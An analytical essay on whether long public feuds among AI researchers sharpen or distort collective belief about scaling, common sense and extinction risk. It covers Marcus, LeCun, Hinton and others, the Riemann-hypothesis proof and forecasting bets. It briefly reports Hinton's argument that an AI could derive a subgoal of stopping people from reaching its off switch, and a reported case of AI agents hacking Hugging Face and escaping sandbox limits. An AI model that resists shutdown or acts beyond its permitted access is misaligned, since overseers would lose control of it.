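# Do Long Public Feuds Between AI Researchers Sharpen or Distort Collective Belief?

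## Which feuds are at issue, and what would sharpening or distortion look like?

Since the late 2010s, a few of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have quarrelled in public over two questions. The first is whether scaling up the method behind today's AI systems can give a machine general intelligence and common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects and people that children pick up without lessons. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued about this for years with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the method's pioneers. The second question is whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. LeCun's opponents on this question are Hinton; Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the method; the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky; and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

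A public feud is a dispute that the same named opponents carry on in public for years. Other researchers, journalists and ordinary readers follow these disputes, and some presumably form their views of AI partly from them. A community's collective belief about a question includes the average view, the spread of views around it, and what members suppose the others think. A feud could improve one of these and damage another.

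### The technology in dispute

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers set the weights by giving the network an example, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers of units. In a 2018 tweet that The Next Web reprinted, LeCun defined it as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions". The gradient is the calculation that gives the direction of each adjustment. A non-linear function is one whose output need not change in proportion to its input, so a network of them can fit very complicated patterns.

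A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very big neural network trained to predict the next word in vast quantities of text. It writes by producing a likely next word, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. Developers now add a long further stage of training. The model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and they adjust its weights towards whatever worked.

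The scaling hypothesis is the claim that AI models will gain most or all of the abilities they now lack if they are given more weights, data and computing power. It is a strong claim because it implies that new ideas aren't required.

Marcus's side of the argument starts from a different picture of thinking, based on symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to symbols regardless of what they stand for. A child who knows the rule for long multiplication can multiply two numbers she has never seen before, whether they have two digits or twenty. A closely related idea is compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts and the relations between them. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the postman" also understands "the postman chased the dog", and knows that the two sentences mean different things. Marcus doubts that deep learning alone achieves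 this reliably.

*A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two traditions. Symbolists insist that rule-based algorithms are crucial to thought, while connectionists hold that enough artificial neurons, with the right measure of error to train on, are the best available path. Neurosymbolic AI is a middle way that combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or other symbolic tools. The article gives an example from 2019, when OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. Deep learning controlled the fingers, but Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional procedure, supplied the solution. Marcus pointed out that the algorithm had done the solving. Others replied that the robot could have learned that part too, with more training. Both remarks could be true, and much of the scaling dispute is similar, with one person describing what a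 system does now and another describing what a bigger one might do.

### Who believes what

LeCun defended deep learning against Marcus on Twitter in 2018, but he has never been enthusiastic about everything that came out of it. He now thinks large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, and he left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to build an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of remarks he made in Seoul, gives his reasoning. He argued that predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. Any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, he said, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself under all conditions. LeCun wants "world models",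 systems that learn how the physical world behaves and can predict the results of their own actions.

LeCun and Marcus both doubt language models, but LeCun's remedy still relies on machine learning, while Marcus's includes symbols. They disagree about how dangerous AI is. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he called Amodei "deluded". Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and thinks that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. In his newsletter piece *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) argued that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but that liability is no substitute for regulation.

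Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun and Bengio for their work on deep learning. His alarm depends on his belief that the method works extremely well. "Now we're creating alien beings", he told the Guardian in October 2026, and people have "a couple of years" to adapt. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), which reports the interview, gives Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades as 10 to 20 per cent. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) sets out how he thinks this could happen without malice. An AI system pursues whatever goal people give it, and it may derive subgoals (intermediate aims that help with the main one) that give it a reason to get rid of people. For instance, a system that has worked out that it cannot finish its job once somebody switches it off has a reason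 to stop people from reaching the switch.

The others on the worried side worry in different ways. Fortune (2025) reported Bengio as saying that a catastrophe such as extinction is so bad that even a 1 per cent chance is unacceptable. A few months later he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution for the biggest risks. He has kept campaigning, and in October 2026 he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Yudkowsky holds the most extreme view. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, his critic El Louadi (2025) reads *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete. Amodei has the most awkward position, since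 his company, Anthropic, builds the technology. In September 2026, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026), he published an essay arguing for a slowdown across the leading AI companies and warning of an existential threat. Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that he is pleased Anthropic gives such warnings.

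Hinton thinks highly of deep learning and fears it, LeCun doubts language models and dismisses the risk of extinction, and Marcus doubts language models and wants regulation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher and vice president at Google, thinks highly of language models and dismisses the risk of extinction. In 2023 he and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across the board) already existed in the models of the day. He, Richards and Lajoie argued the same year in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction may keep people from dealing with the harm that AI does to society now. According to the introduction to a recent interview with him by MIT's Poggio Lab, he still contends that language models are actually intelligent, not just imitating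 intelligence.

| | Today's language models | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Very capable, and soon more so | 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction |
| Yann LeCun | A dead end | "Zero concerns" |
| Gary Marcus | Far from general intelligence | Will cost lives; needs regulation |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | Already general in the main respects | Extinction is a distraction from present harms |

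Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also belongs in the last row. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports his verdict on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later, Huang dismissed Hinton's percentage as "not grounded on science". Huang has money at stake, but so do LeCun, whose company is a bet against language models, and Amodei, whose company sells them. Commercial interest does not divide these people into camps any better than their views on scaling do.

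Researchers who agree about what the models can do may disagree about risk or regulation. A reader who divides the field into believers and sceptics will probably group Marcus with LeCun and then be wrong about what one of them thinks of regulation, or will assume that anyone impressed by the models must also be frightened of them.

### Four tests

A feud sharpens collective belief if it leaves people closer to the truth, or at least better informed about how uncertain they should be. It distorts collective belief if it moves them further from the truth, divides them for no good reason, or gives them a false picture of one another. We can look for these effects using four checks.

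To operationalise a claim is to restate it as a test with a date, a pass mark and a judge. Many of the opponents' claims lack these, so it is hard to tell whether they have failed. In November 2018 Marcus tweeted that he would eat his proverbial hat, or give to charity, if someone showed him a "deep net that can invent math and astronomy". That leaves open whether a network that proves a new theorem counts, who decides, and by when. The claim that AGI has arrived has the same problem, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who made it, wrote that the term means different things to different people. Marcus (2023) rejected their conclusion in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, but people who define AGI differently can argue indefinitely about whether it has arrived.

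Constantin describes Hinton's figure as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, whereas Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, describes it as the chance of societal collapse, a much milder and presumably likelier event. Hinton has called such estimates a "wild guess" and says he is not predicting anything specific. He uses the number to argue for caution, since nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. That may be a good argument, but nobody can score it as a forecast.

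One test is whether the feud settled a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. Many loud disagreements are not about cruxes. If Bengio means his remark about 1 per cent, then persuading him that the danger is 5 per cent rather than 20 would not change what he thinks governments should do. An event can also leave the crux unsettled. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed leaky "sandboxes" (the sealed-off environments in which developers run risky software), said that the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do, and came away with no concerns at all. Hinton, speaking of rogue agents that learn to talk to each other, said that people had dismissed the idea as science fiction a few years ago, "and it's all happened". A better question for the two of them might be whether competent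 engineers can reliably contain such agents.

One sign of sharpening would be that average belief became more accurate. For yes-or-no events, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

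Suppose ten people each give an event a 40 per cent chance, and it happens. Each has a squared error of (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. If five had instead said 5 per cent and five 75 per cent, the average forecast would still be 40 per cent, and its error would still be 0.36. But the first five would each have an error of (1 − 0.05)², about 0.90, and the other five would each have (1 − 0.75)², about 0.06, so the mean individual error would be about 0.48.

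The extra 0.12 is no accident of the numbers. For any group,

mean individual error = error of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts,

where the variance is the average squared distance from the group's mean. Here everyone stands 35 points from the mean, and 0.35² is 0.1225. Had the event not happened, the two mean errors would have been 0.16 and about 0.28, with the same gap between them. So when the average stays put, a wider spread always makes the typical member's forecast worse, whichever way things turn out.

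This counts against feuds less than it seems to. Someone who can see all ten forecasts and average them loses nothing from the split. The divided group also has five people who were nearly right, while the unanimous group has none. If the group notices who they were and listens to them next time, the quarrel was worthwhile. But one event is weak evidence of good judgement, because a lucky guess looks the same. Checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, takes many forecasts.

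It is also hard to tell whether the feuds caused any improvement in belief. People's beliefs about AI may well be more accurate now than in 2018, but people have also had eight years of watching and using AI systems, which could have corrected those beliefs without the feuds. To credit the feuds, we would want evidence that people who followed them corrected their beliefs sooner than people who didn't.

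Finally, a feud might polarise people's views or mislead them about what others think. A group polarises when its views move into separate clusters, as when ten people who all said 40 per cent end up at 5 and 75. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, and it can become wrong even when nobody's own view has changed. Suppose the ten still agree on 40 per cent, but the only people they ever hear on the subject are two famous opponents, one at each extreme. Each of the ten might wrongly conclude that the other nine have split into camps, and might keep quiet for fear of being the odd one out. This mistake would not affect their Brier scores, so to find it a pollster would also have to ask each person what they think the others said.

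## What is the scaling and common-sense dispute about, and has it narrowed?

The dispute over scaling and common sense began with the question of how much engineers should build into a machine before it learns anything. LeCun and Marcus debated this at New York University on 5 October 2017. The organisers' announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* from the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, presents it as AI's nature–nurture debate. LeCun held that machines could rely mostly on general mechanisms for learning from the environment, while Marcus held that such systems would stay limited unless they had more built in from the start.

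LeCun and Marcus both wanted some structure built into networks. LeCun became known for his work on convolution, which builds in the fact that a shape is the same wherever it appears in a picture. Marcus wanted much more built in, partly because he and his colleagues had found that seven-month-old babies could pick up abstract rules from two minutes of examples. If a network with only convolution built in had learnt grammar or everyday physics, that would have been evidence against his view. It is harder to say what would have been evidence against LeCun's, because when a network fails, its defenders can always say it needed more data.

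### The 2018 paper

Three months later Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, set out ten problems with the method, warned that it "may well be approaching a wall", and proposed a remedy. He made three separate claims, which both sides have run together ever since:

- The reliability claim is that more data and computing power will not stop these systems from failing on cases unlike their training examples.
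- The symbols claim is that AI needs symbolic machinery to reason.
- The understanding claim is that current systems do not understand what they are doing.

Reliability and understanding are separate issues, since a pocket calculator is reliable but understands nothing. LeCun now accepts something close to the reliability claim, but he is looking for a solution in a different kind of learning rather than in symbols.

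To support the reliability claim, Marcus went back to an experiment he had run in 1997. He trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and used only even numbers for training. The networks could copy even numbers they had not been trained on, but they failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, for example, they produced 14.

The training examples were all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so the output unit for the last digit learnt to stay off. Training could not have taught it to copy a 1, because the adjustment to each connection is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds it. The input unit for the last digit was off in every example, so the connections leading out of it never changed. Given 15, which is 1111, the networks returned 1110, which is 14. Adding more units or layers made no difference.

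A rule such as "the output equals the input" contains a variable, so it covers numbers that nobody has tried. Marcus's networks had instead learnt what happens near their examples, in a region he called the training space. He wrote that deep learning did not yet have a general way to work outside it. A network that reliably did so would have proved him wrong.

Adding some odd numbers to the training set is also an easy way around the problem. Marcus partly conceded this, writing that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". So the practical question was how much of what people want from AI lies inside the training space of a network trained on most of the internet's text, and in 2018 nobody had such a network to examine.

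His more recent evidence supported the same conclusion. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 systems that answered questions about a paragraph. When they added an irrelevant sentence to the text, average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent. In the video game Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, one AI system had seemed to discover that tunnelling through the wall was the best tactic. Researchers at the company Vicarious found that a more efficient successor failed when they changed the height of the paddle or added a wall in mid-screen.

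Marcus concluded that the tunnelling system did not really understand what a tunnel or a wall is. An experimenter can test this claim by changing the game a little and seeing whether the system keeps its skill. But if the skill survives every change anyone can think of and a critic still says the system does not understand, the critic means something other than what the system can do, and experiments of this kind will not settle the disagreement.

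To test common sense, Marcus offered questions he had collected with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. One asked whether Prince William or his baby son is the taller, another whether a polyester shirt would do as a salad ingredient, and a third which of the two ends up with a hole when somebody pushes a pin into a carrot. Marcus thought that deep learning had little to offer on such questions and that nobody had even tried to use it on them. Any leading chatbot now answers all three. Marcus could reply that these questions and their answers have been online for years, partly because of him, which is why he also proposed larger challenges. One was to watch any video and answer open questions about the characters' motives. Another was to build a robot that could put up a tent or assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions. He gave no dates or pass marks for these challenges.

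He proposed combining deep learning for perception with symbolic systems for inference and abstraction. He did not want to abandon deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers, and he admitted that symbolic systems on their own had often proved brittle.

### The reception

The replies came within 72 hours, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine learning researcher, wrote ten tweets arguing that deep networks learn representations as well as mappings. His example was a translation system, which reads the whole sentence, represents it in memory and then writes the translation. He said it does this better than anything symbolic AI ever produced. LeCun agreed. He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning (training on examples labelled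 with the right answers), and said the number of Marcus's valuable recommendations was "exactly zero".

The remark about supervised learning has held up well. Much of Marcus's case rested on the method's need for many labelled examples, and a language model needs no labels because the text already supplies the next word it is trained to predict. Marcus anticipated this reply, writing that systems that learn without labels would still need large amounts of data and would still lack explicit variables. He was certainly right about the data.

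By that November LeCun was tweeting that deep learning would be "part of the solution" and that everyone could see something was missing, which is compatible with Marcus's view that deep learning needed supplementing. The software company BigML (2019) remarked on its blog that the two men were talking past each other, and that LeCun seemed basically to agree with Marcus "in a way that's unsatisfying for Marcus". Much of the remaining dispute was about Marcus's standing as a critic. In the account Nautilus published, Marcus complained that LeCun had falsely accused him of hating deep learning and had denied his right to criticise it because he did not develop algorithms. LeCun challenged Marcus to stop making a career of criticism and propose a practical alternative.

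### Bengio and Marcus, December 2019

Marcus got a friendlier hearing from Bengio, whose institute in Montreal hosted a two-hour debate between them on 23 December 2019. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* describes it as "remarkably civil". AIhub (2020) reported that the two found common ground on hybrid systems but differed over terminology and the histories of the methods.

The reading lists on the event's official page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, suggest a substantive difference between the two men. Marcus assigned his paper on the babies and chapters from his books, while Bengio assigned his own work on how a network might learn to disentangle causal mechanisms. Marcus had listed causation among his ten problems and complained that few people in deep learning had tried to deal with it. Bengio was trying to, but he wanted the network to learn the causal mechanisms itself.

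The differences over terminology mattered more than they may have seemed to at the time, because Marcus and Bengio had come closer partly by broadening their terms. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) quotes Marcus's definition at the time of an effective hybrid, a system that can "routinely acquire, represent, and manipulate abstract knowledge" and use it to reason about an internal model of the world. This definition doesn't require the knowledge to take the form of explicit symbols, or an engineer to put it there. In a later conversation in MIT Technology Review, Marcus recalled Bengio saying that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based, and argued for symbols on the ground that they underlie almost all the world's software. If deep learning is anything modelled on neurons, and symbol manipulation is nearly anything a programmer writes, it is hard to imagine a result that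 would refute either man.

### Language models and the wall

Marcus took a sharper position when language models arrived. From autumn 2019 he attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he wrote that expecting reasoning to emerge from ever larger training corpora was "like waiting for a miracle". He thought the effort going into word prediction might be better spent on techniques for building and reasoning over explicit cognitive models. LeCun accused him of fighting a rearguard action.

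This claim was easier to refute than most of those from 2018 because it specified that more text would not produce reasoning. Today's models reason far better than GPT-2, but developers no longer rely on text alone. They add the long further stage of training on tasks, and they give the models tools. The claim about text is therefore technically unrefuted, but the broader view behind it looks weaker. Marcus thought explicit models were necessary, and as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the extra training adds none and only adjusts the weights of the same sort of network.

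In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in Nautilus. He challenged the scaling laws, the regular curves that researchers had found when they plotted a model's prediction error against its size, data and computing power. Roughly, each tenfold increase cuts the reducible part of the error by the same proportion. Marcus objected first that these are observations like Moore's law for computer chips, not laws of nature, and might stop holding. His second objection was that the curves do not measure what matters, "genuine comprehension". Continued progress along the curves would answer the first objection, but even a perfect curve would not answer the second, and he did not say what score on what test would.

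LeCun repeatedly mocked the title. In his 2024 retrospective, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus wrote that he "would absolutely raise the same concerns".

Hinton, by contrast, moved away from Marcus, and he has moved further than anyone else in the dispute. In 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight, because it depended on labelled data. Marcus's 2018 paper praised Hinton's courage and used his doubts to support its argument. But language models removed the need for labels, and that seems to have removed Hinton's doubts. His alarm about AI also implies that he rejects the idea of a wall.

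### LeCun's turn

LeCun moved towards Marcus on one of the three claims. In 2022 he and Jacob Browning, a philosopher, wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe". That summer he published a plan for AI centred on a "configurable predictive world model". He told the technology site ZDNet that current methods were necessary but not sufficient, and that AI systems needed to be able to reason. He later said on a podcast that there was "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI just by scaling language models, and he has since founded AMI Labs on that view.

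Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, set seven of LeCun's remarks beside similar, earlier remarks of his own. The best pair concerns a ladder. In 2012 Marcus wrote in the New Yorker that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. In 2022 LeCun said, "we built this ladder, but we want to go to the moon". Marcus declined at that point to accuse him of plagiarism, and thought LeCun had probably reached his conclusions honestly. When the Wall Street Journal later profiled LeCun and his new company, Marcus accused him of "plagiarism of ideas" and extended the charge to convolution, which he traced to Kunihiko Fukushima's work of 1979–80.

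Marcus's complaint about priority is fair on language models, since he was criticising them in 2019 and LeCun attacked him for it. Marcus now also says that LeCun turned sharply against them only when ChatGPT eclipsed Meta. That charge is weaker, because Marcus's own 2022 article, written before ChatGPT came out, quotes LeCun's line about the heat death of the universe. LeCun did praise one of Meta's language models as "amazing work" that November, but he could have admired the model and still thought the approach would lead nowhere.

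The idea of learning a world model does not look borrowed from Marcus either. In his 2018 paper, Marcus described a proposal by LeCun to train systems to predict each frame of a video from the one before, citing a 2017 paper that LeCun co-wrote, and judged that it would not solve the problems on his list. Learning how the world behaves by predicting it is central to what LeCun now proposes. Marcus himself gives credit for earlier work to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks who was adding world models to them around 1990.

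LeCun's position on symbols is less clear. He, Hinton and Bengio ended a 2015 review by calling for new paradigms to replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions with operations on large vectors (lists of numbers). In 2022 he and Browning wrote that everyone in deep learning agrees "symbolic manipulation is a necessary feature" of human-like AI. Marcus called this a rewriting of history. The two statements are consistent if LeCun means that networks should learn to manipulate symbols, rather than have engineers build in that ability. By then LeCun and Marcus agreed that scaling alone was not enough, but according to Marcus they still disagreed about innateness, the subject of the 2017 debate.

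The Journal's profile portrayed LeCun as a lone doubter. Marcus objected that in a recent survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, a large majority of respondents doubted that language models would lead to AGI. If he reads the survey correctly, the profile misled readers about what AI researchers believe by presenting a majority view as LeCun's alone.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

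The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about how regularly prime numbers occur. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to n never differs by much more than the square root of n from the number expected if each whole number x were prime by chance with probability 1/ln(x). Up to a million, the expected number is about 78,630 and the true count is 78,498. The difference is about 130, and the square root of a million is 1,000.

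On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He released the proof as 17.4 million lines of code rather than an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

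Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. He wrote that a brilliant mathematician had steered the work and that AI could not have done it alone. The solution also relied on Lean, which Marcus classes as symbolic AI, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more built over years. Other fields, he argued, have no such library and no easy way to check an answer. The episode reminded him of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he described as an amazing use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else".

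Some evidence supports the point about human guidance. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis when staff simply asked it to try, though it produced a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* noted that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a proof. Three months later, the problem was solved with Alpöge guiding the AI.

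Alpöge divides the credit differently in a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says that he saw how to combine two ideas in a toy setting and guided the work to the right analogue of it, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". One of his examples is Claude's suggestion about how many times to repeat a certain construction, which he thought would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Alpöge works for Anthropic and his letter is effusive, so his account should be discounted somewhat, but he also had good reason to keep the credit for himself. Marcus's remark that nobody had introduced new techniques is hard to reconcile with the letter, which describes the ideas in the toy setting as new. Marcus also repeated the length of 250,000 pages given in the letter. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI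 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000.

Lean, a symbolic system, checked the argument that Claude and Alpöge had found. It could reject bad steps, but they still had to think of good ones. These roles were nearly the reverse of those in OpenAI's robot hand, where a symbolic algorithm did the solving.

Marcus had asked a more precise question in October, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, published with comments by the mathematician Terence Tao, Marcus (2026) asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. In the first case the network did the reasoning and Lean only checked it, while in the second Lean's error messages helped guide the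 search, which makes Lean part of the reasoning system. Lean may also have been used to grade the model's proofs during training. Marcus wrote that the system might be a step towards AGI or might be a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever", and that it was impossible to tell which from OpenAI's report.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. About 42 per cent of these results came with a complete Lean certificate, leaving about 216 without one. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Aaronson adds that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have been retracted. If all three withdrawn proofs were uncertified, about one in 70 of the uncertified proofs had failed within days, and more may fail as people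 read them.

Both camps can use these numbers. The model evidently can find a sound argument without a finished Lean proof, which counts against the idea that the symbolic part does the reasoning. But the proofs that never fail are the ones a symbolic system has checked, which is roughly what one would expect if the reliability claim were right. The figures don't measure how much Lean contributed to training. A fair test of that would need two models, one of them trained without a proof checker.

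The charge of brute force fits the October results badly. Each took, on average, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had compared an earlier AI proof about the equations of fluid motion to Deep Blue, and Scientific American took him to mean a major change in how people think about machine intelligence. Marcus instead uses Deep Blue's match as an example of a dead end. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose language model. Marcus's objection still applies, though, because it concerns the conditions for success (a checker and a huge library) and not the model.

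In his post, Marcus argues about guidance, generality, trustworthiness and profit, but never says that Claude doesn't understand the proof. The mathematicians who worry about understanding mostly mean their own, and seventeen million lines of code do not give anyone that understanding. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Golden (2026), in *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, that a reader who has worked through an ordinary paper should come away with "a deep understanding of why something is true".

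### Does "neurosymbolic" still separate the camps?

Claude plus Lean is a neural network working with a symbolic tool, so it meets the broad definition of neurosymbolic AI, and Marcus can claim the proof as a success for hybrids. Connectionists can reply that they always expected networks to use tools, as people use pencils and calculators. Each side is revising its earlier position a little. The 2015 review called for replacing rule-based symbol manipulation, not for using it as a tool. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) also argue that connectionists before and after about 2010 have had different goals, mechanisms and scientific questions, so it is doubtful that a single tradition "always" expected anything.

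In 2018 Marcus predicted a different division of labour, with networks used for perception and symbols for inference. In the Riemann proof, the network did much of the inference. But he also pointed to early hybrids he thought promising, including one from a 2016 paper on neural programming co-written by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic.

Part of the trouble is that "neurosymbolic" covers several quite different things, and only one of them still divides people.

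| Meaning of "neurosymbolic" | Example | Do connectionists object? |
|---|---|---|
| A network works with a separate symbolic tool | Claude and Lean | No |
| A network and a symbolic program each attempt the task, and engineers combine their answers | AlexNot with a neural network | Seldom |
| Symbol-like structure forms inside a network as it learns | A network that encodes each item of a list together with its position | No, this would suit them |
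| Engineers build symbolic machinery into the model itself | The programme Marcus has defended since the 1990s | Yes |

The second row comes from Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). They wrote AlexNot, a program with no neural network, to solve ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with the neural network that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, better than either alone. This is decent evidence that symbolic methods help when computing power is scarce, as it is under the contest's rules, but it doesn't show whether the largest models need them.

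*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) bears on the third row. It presents a technique for finding symbolic structure in neural networks and applies it to networks ranging from a small one that reverses lists to a language model doing arithmetic, logic and coding. The structure is a tensor product representation. To store the list "A, B", a network multiplies the vector for A by a vector meaning "first", multiplies the vector for B by a vector meaning "second", and adds the results. The list "B, A" uses the same vectors but gives a different total, which is the least that compositionality requires. If ordinary training reliably produces this structure, Marcus was right that minds need something like symbols, and LeCun was right that engineers don't have to build them in.

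So people no longer divide by label, but they still divide over the 2017 question of what to build in. Marcus's Riemann post has also exposed a newer disagreement that could be settled. He thinks the mathematical successes depend on formal checking and will not carry over to fields such as medicine or business. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also thinks testability marks the limit, but he expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and adds that improving AI can itself be tested. Marcus and Yudkowsky agree about what made the proof possible but disagree about how much of the world resembles mathematics. One test would be to track new models' error rates on work that no program can check, such as drafting a contract or making a diagnosis, and see whether they fall along with the failures in mathematics.

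## Have the feuds produced bets that someone could lose?

Marcus and Yudkowsky could keep disagreeing for years about what AI will do outside mathematics, because neither has said what he would count as losing. A bet requires both sides to say so in advance. Any proper test needs a date, a pass mark and a judge, and a bet adds stakes. Each of the four takes more care to set than one might expect.

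*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an unusually careful example. Some people expect AI to cause explosive economic growth, a prediction so vague that almost no outcome could disprove it. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others turned it into a bet on one official statistic, American output per head after inflation. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, that figure is at least 15 per cent above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier.

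The parties agreed the terms in two days on the social network X, and several clauses guard against winning by accident. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump does not count. The population includes only humans, in case official statistics one day count AI systems. If a figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the parties wait for the statisticians' third estimate.

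MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000, which is odds of 4 to 1. Someone who risks $1 to win $4 breaks even on average if the event has a 20 per cent chance, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. So anyone betting for the money on MacAskill's side should think the chance is above 20 per cent, and anyone on Moll's side should think it is below. A more precise estimate can't be inferred from the odds, since Moll would have reason to accept them at either 15 per cent or 1 per cent.

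### Five pictures

Most bets between AI commentators concern what a system will be able to do by a certain date. The best documented one began in June 2022, when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was testing OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, which tended to draw the right things in the wrong arrangement. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut.

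This is a failure of compositionality, which Marcus has said is mainly what he means when he says AI has hit a wall. Alexander guessed that a slightly better model would fix most such errors within months. A reader using the name Vitor replied that the errors came from the lack of "an actual internal world model", and that truly solving the problem looked "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence.

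They agreed to give the best image generator of 1 June 2025 five prompts, which asked for these scenes:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that is carrying a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory who is looking at a cat wearing a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
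- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

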